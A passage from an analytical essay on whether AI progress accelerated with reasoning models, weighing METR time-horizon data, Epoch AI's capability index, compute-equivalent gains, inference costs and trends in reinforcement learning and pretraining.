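The April date is weaker evidence against the reasoning explanation than it looks, because the method required the two lines to meet and so could not fit a jump. If there was a jump in September 2024, connected lines could approximate it only by starting the steeper line too early. Epoch AI's later analysis, which fits the lines separately, shows the size of this effect. The reasoning line is 4.7 points higher in September 2024 and rises about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the other line 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. No reasoning model existed then, but a method that connects the lines would tend to place the bend somewhere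 between that date and September.

The interval is also wide because the fit used only 17 record-setting models. Two connected lines did better than a single line in 80% to 90% of resampled versions of the data, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra bend. So the pace probably changed, but the change cannot be dated to a particular month from these data. Epoch AI also did not compare the two-line model with a smooth exponential in this analysis.

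### Ordinary models on the faster line

The better objection is that some models improved quickly without writing long reasoning. These are METR's estimates, in minutes, on its original tasks, as listed in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Release | Horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 2.5–9.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6.4 | 2.9–12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 | 9.5–34.4 |
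| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.2 | 11.6–40.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29.6 | 14.0–59.1 |
| GPT-4o (updated) | November 2024 | 9.2 | 4.2–18.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 | 17.6–84.4 |

The longest horizon among Anthropic's models almost tripled between February and June 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet then did slightly better than o1-preview. On this measure, the two Claude 3.5 models look like part of the faster trend.

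Measurement error could explain some of this. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although the models came out 15 months apart and Sonnet was obviously more capable. On the original tasks, that overlap is tiny, but the intervals for o1-preview and both Claude 3.5 models overlap almost completely, so the data cannot establish which of those three was best.

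Anthropic may also have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks before its models wrote long reasoning. A verifiable reward, such as passing tests, works just as well on short answers, and DeepSeek had published GRPO by early 2024. If so, the new training method could have started the acceleration, and long reasoning could have added to it a few months later. This is a guess, because outsiders do not know how Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

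Better data could have had the same effect. If developers put more and cleaner software-engineering material into pretraining and instruction tuning, models would improve at METR's tasks without any reinforcement learning on those tasks.

The ECI fits both of these explanations. In October 2024 the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, about 1 point above the line for ordinary models and more than 4 below the line for reasoning models. Its lead on work like METR's software tasks therefore did not extend to the broad range of benchmarks. Something other than long reasoning probably sped up progress in programming during 2024, while the wider jump on the ECI came with the reasoning models.

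### Whether the scales are even

A change in slope means little if the units change size along the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that every existing measure of AI capability has this problem. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that one more ECI point, or one more doubling of the time horizon, is always the same amount of improvement.

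Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, re-examined METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems could solve it, and compared it with how long the task took people. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

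The record horizon passed through this easy stretch in 2024, when it rose from under 10 minutes to 39. Part of that year's acceleration therefore probably reflects the measurement scale rather than faster improvement in the models. But the horizon kept growing fast at longer task lengths, where difficulty again rises steadily with length. On the original tasks, it rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 119 days. That is slower than METR's headline figure of 89 days but much faster than the long-run figure of 196.

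Lewis's objection weakens the evidence for a steeper slope more than the evidence for a jump. Stretching or squeezing the scale can turn a bend into a straight line, but it cannot change the order of the models. On any such scale, o3 scores higher than GPT-4.1, which was released the same week, and o1 scores higher than GPT-4.5, although o1 is two months older.

### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can verify the answer, and both the ECI and the time horizon give more weight to such tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR released in November 2026, which included longer and more open-ended tasks.

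In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show that models are weaker at such work. To tell whether they are also improving at it more slowly, METR would need scores on the same tasks from models going back to 2023.

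### A second acceleration at Anthropic

Progress may have sped up again since then. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached that conclusion.

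The public ECI scores show the same pattern for Anthropic. Its scores rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the industry's best score did not speed up in the same way, and Fable 5 was only half a point above the straight trend line for reasoning models. Sonnet 4.5 had been 5 points below that line, so about a third of Anthropic's 15.6-point gain between the two models came from catching up with the frontier.

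## Is it still scaling? Where the gains came from

Trend lines can show that progress sped up, but not what developers did to cause it. Before 2024, the usual explanation for better models was scaling, which means using more computation, and nearly all of it went into pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Reasoning models then got much better results with little extra pretraining.

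Some observers saw this as a break with scaling. Lee (2024) noted in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* that for a year the leading companies had released smaller models that performed surprisingly well, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining might be reaching its limits and that companies were turning to reasoning instead.

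Others argue that more computation still produces better results, but that developers now use more of it for reinforcement learning and for generating answers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that METR's time horizon and the compute used for training have both grown exponentially since 2019. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argues that the newer methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

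Both sides could be partly right, since developers can invent a new method and then scale it. They disagree about how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the computation developers put into it.

### Worth about ten times the pretraining

One way to measure a new method is to ask how much extra pretraining would have done the same job. The answer is the method's *compute-equivalent gain*. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated it for reasoning models in August 2025:

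1. They collected the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts score from compute.
2. They took o1's score and read off the curve how much pretraining an ordinary GPT model would need to match it.
3. They divided that amount by the compute used to train GPT-4o, which they treated as o1's counterpart without reasoning training.

On the GPQA Diamond science questions, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its training compute to match o1, while the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to that compute. Comparisons on two mathematics tests and between other pairs of OpenAI models gave multiples of the same order, around 10.

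The uncertainty is large, partly because of the shape of the curve. A typical S-shaped curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, m is the value of x at which the score is 50%, and k is the steepness. If the ordinary model lies on the curve with a score of s₀ and the reasoning model scores s₁, the compute-equivalent gain is

10^((L(s₁) − L(s₀)) / k), where L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

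If ten times the compute raises an ordinary model's score from 50% to 75%, k is about 1.1. A reasoning model that reaches 75% then has a gain of 10, and one that reaches 90% has a gain of 100. A 15-point difference in one test score therefore changes the estimated gain tenfold.

The curve itself is doubtful. OpenAI's later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so the gain from reasoning may be larger than Epoch AI's figure. Some test questions may also have been in the training data. For the largest gains, nobody could run the imagined comparison, because there is not enough text to pretrain a model that large in the usual way.

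Epoch AI made a similar estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The central estimate was again a gain of about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. Because users could turn thinking off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI could also separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. These gains multiply, so a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

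Even with thinking off, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to training was therefore also due to longer answers.

Reasoning models outscored their ordinary counterparts on most kinds of test. Epoch AI compared the two groups' average scores on all the benchmarks in its database that had such pairs. On about 10% of the benchmarks, the reasoning models did essentially no better, and on most of the rest they scored more than 5 percentage points higher. They showed little sign of a gain on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction.

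Both are harder to train for than mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This does not explain every result, because reasoning models also did better on some visual tests and on AidanBench, which asks for original answers to open questions. Benchmarks also favour closed questions with checkable answers, so the 10% probably understates the share of ordinary work that did not benefit.

### Pairs of models on one scale

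The ECI covers a wider range of tests than the three used for these estimates. The table gives the scores of three pairs in Epoch AI's data, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking versions of July 2025 | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) |
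| GPT-4o (November 2024) and o1 | 129.4 (125.0–131.2) | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |

The gains range from about 6 to 13 points, and the two intervals do not overlap in any pair. At their earlier pace, ordinary models took about a year to gain 6 points.

None of the pairs perfectly isolates the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that V3 was partly distilled from an early version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on an older base model, V2.5. V3 therefore already had some of the benefits of reasoning training, so the 6.6-point gap probably understates them. R1 also learned from examples and human preferences, and Alibaba may have used some reinforcement learning on the Qwen Instruct model.

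GPT-4.5 is the best available test of the alternative, more pretraining without reasoning training. This very large model scored 137.6 (134.9–139.4), 8 points more than GPT-4o, so more pretraining did help. But the slightly older o1 beat GPT-4.5 by 5 points, and GPT-5 later beat it by 12. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

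OpenAI's data on pretraining make the comparison sharper. *Pretraining loss* is the −log p that pretraining minimises, averaged over text the model has not seen. A lower loss means better prediction.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

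| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 41%. GPT-4.5 gave it about 42% and gained 10 points on the index, while o3 gained 22 points with no improvement in prediction. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

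One doubt about Epoch AI's pairs is that OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, which Ho and Berg thought possible. Even if it did, the near-equal losses suggest that o3's base model was no better at prediction than GPT-4o's, at least on the code OpenAI used for the test.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The update did not write long reasoning, so its 3-point gain probably came from other changes after pretraining. Better pretraining data is therefore a less likely explanation for how well the update did on METR's software tasks.

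Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Good pretraining guarantees a minimum level of ability, and later training can take the model well beyond it.

### What models can do without writing it out

If most of the gain depends on written reasoning, models should have improved more slowly at tasks they must answer without it. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and several colleagues tested this in June 2026 in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and had them answer without reasoning in writing first. For each model, they then estimated, as METR does, how long people take to answer questions that the model gets right half the time.

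Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes. Since 2019 this horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days, compared with every 182 days in METR's original series, where models could write out their reasoning. At those rates, the horizon would have grown about 8-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, and about 76-fold with it. The researchers report that the two trends separate after GPT-4 and attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

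However, the 95% interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's 182. METR's tasks are also different. Most are software projects that an agent completes over many steps, and no one could do a long project without writing anything down. Forcing an immediate answer may also put reasoning models at a disadvantage, because their training included little of it.

The researchers also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini needed to solve a question. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that required about 1,500 of these tokens without writing out any reasoning itself. This second horizon doubled every 437 days, with a much narrower interval of 341 to 571. Models have therefore kept improving at answering without written reasoning, but at a modest and fairly steady pace.

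### A leap on ARC-AGI and its price

In December 2024 OpenAI showed how much a developer could improve a model's results by using more computation on each answer. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. A preview version of o3 solved 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computation.

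The extra computation added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling. The cheaper setting already accounted for most of the rise from 5%, although even that was expensive by the standards of the time. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the result does not measure the effect of reasoning training alone.

The price then fell quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, estimated that the o3 preview had cost about $4,500 per puzzle at its highest setting. In December 2025, it found that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, almost 390 times cheaper. With scores that high, the original test can barely distinguish the leading models of late 2026, and the foundation has moved on to harder versions.

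### Ord's argument about the cost of each answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that most of the benefit of reasoning training requires extra computation for every answer. Like Ho and Berg, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he accounted for the length of their answers.

He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points lay roughly on a straight line, so each doubling of tokens raised the score by about the same amount. He then followed the line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between the older model's score and the line at that length is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement came from writing more tokens.

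| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's shares are much larger than Epoch AI's even split because he attributed the effect of the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote with thinking off to longer answers, while Epoch AI attributed it to training. A straight line fits only roughly near 0% or 100%, but Ord found that using a curve did not change the conclusion.

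The distinction matters commercially because a company pays for training once but pays to generate every answer. If it spends $10 million on training and then serves a billion answers, the training adds one cent to the cost of each. If an answer that used to cost one cent to generate now needs 30 times as many tokens, it costs 30 cents, however many answers the company sells.

Reasoning training still mattered, because it taught the newer model to use the extra length, as Ord acknowledges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably not have gained 28 points on MATH if someone had just let it write 30 times as much. Ord's figures separate a company's one-time costs from its recurring costs, rather than two independent causes of the improvement.

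The main reply to the argument is that prices fall quickly. In August 2025, eight months after the full release of o1, OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, which scored 141.1 on the ECI, within two points of o1. OpenAI charged $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, compared with $60 for o1. GPT-5 nano may need more tokens to answer the same question, but it is very unlikely to need 150 times as many. A level of ability that requires expensive reasoning when it first appears can therefore become cheap within a year.

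This reply works for any fixed level of ability, but less well for users who always want the best model. Lower prices also encourage people to use models more, so the cost of answering still constrains the industry. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply (*AI scaling*).

### How far reinforcement learning scales

The case for continuity is strongest if reinforcement learning responds to more computation as predictably as pretraining does. The step from o1 to o3 fits that idea. OpenAI said that it had used about ten times as much computation as before for both training and reasoning, and o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1 on the ECI. But the announcement does not separate the effects of training and reasoning, and 4.4 points is a small gain for ten times the computation.

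Such increases were practical at first because reinforcement learning used only a small share of total compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. After about two such steps, a company can no longer expand this stage without greatly increasing total compute, so further progress has to come from larger budgets or better methods.

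Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in 2025 on measuring how the gains grow. They described a model's score after an amount C of reinforcement learning as

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the score rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times achieves 99%. Many details of the training changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while a few changed the ceiling itself. When the researchers extended one run to 100,000 GPU-hours, its score followed the curve they had fitted to the earlier part.

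Reinforcement learning is predictable in this sense, but its gains on a given set of problems run out. A developer can get further gains by adding harder or more varied tasks, or by starting with a better base model. That would explain how the best models could keep improving while each training run levelled off.

The same change may have reached different companies at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed in late 2026 that the ECI trend for OpenAI's models roughly doubled its pace in 2024, while the trend for Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. METR attributes Anthropic's speed-up mostly to AI doing AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could be due to the company's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so his explanation works only if the company didn't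 train such models at large scale until late that year.

### Pretraining picks up again

Lee and Caputo had good reason to think that pretraining had stalled. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 models. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

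Since February 2026, the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. The average probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year in relative terms, and now rises by about 17%. Reasoning training cannot have caused the speedup directly, because OpenAI measured the base models.

A delay at OpenAI may explain the sudden change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the wall that some observers described in 2024 came at least partly from OpenAI's problems rather than from a limit of the method.

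The data have weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss may look too high and hide some progress. The change does not affect the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which use the same tokens.

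In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model access it. Better base models should therefore make reinforcement learning more productive, and the leading models of late 2026 probably owe their gains to both stages of training.

### Better methods or more compute

Compute spending accounts for only part of the gains from either stage. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more from the same computation, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The statement does not cover every model,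 so the largest may have used more.

Outsiders usually estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much compute. All seven 2026 Claude models in Epoch AI's data score at least 152 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4. GPT-4o would have needed about ten times its compute to match o1 by pretraining alone, so a less than fivefold increase cannot account for a gap this large.

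Researchers have tried to put a yearly rate on these improvements, and the results depend on what they count:

- For pretraining alone between 2012 and 2023, an earlier estimate found that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 3 each year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a combined index of many tests, puts the improvement at about 6 times a year.
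- *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes later training and arrives at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

A comment on the post points out that the highest estimate depends heavily on a few models. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for what they could do, so the next models to match them looked extraordinarily efficient. Without those two models, the commenter expects an estimate close to earlier ones.

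At the rates above, the tenfold gain from early reasoning models was large but not unheard of. It equals about two years of progress at 3 times a year, or 15 months at 6 times a year. It was unusual for so much of the gain to come from one method within a few months.

Better methods include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made pretraining 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training procedures made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny compared with commercial ones, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

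Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover and test better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasts that investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. If they are right, a slowdown in compute would eventually slow the improvement of methods too, including those, such as reasoning training, that at first needed little compute of their own.
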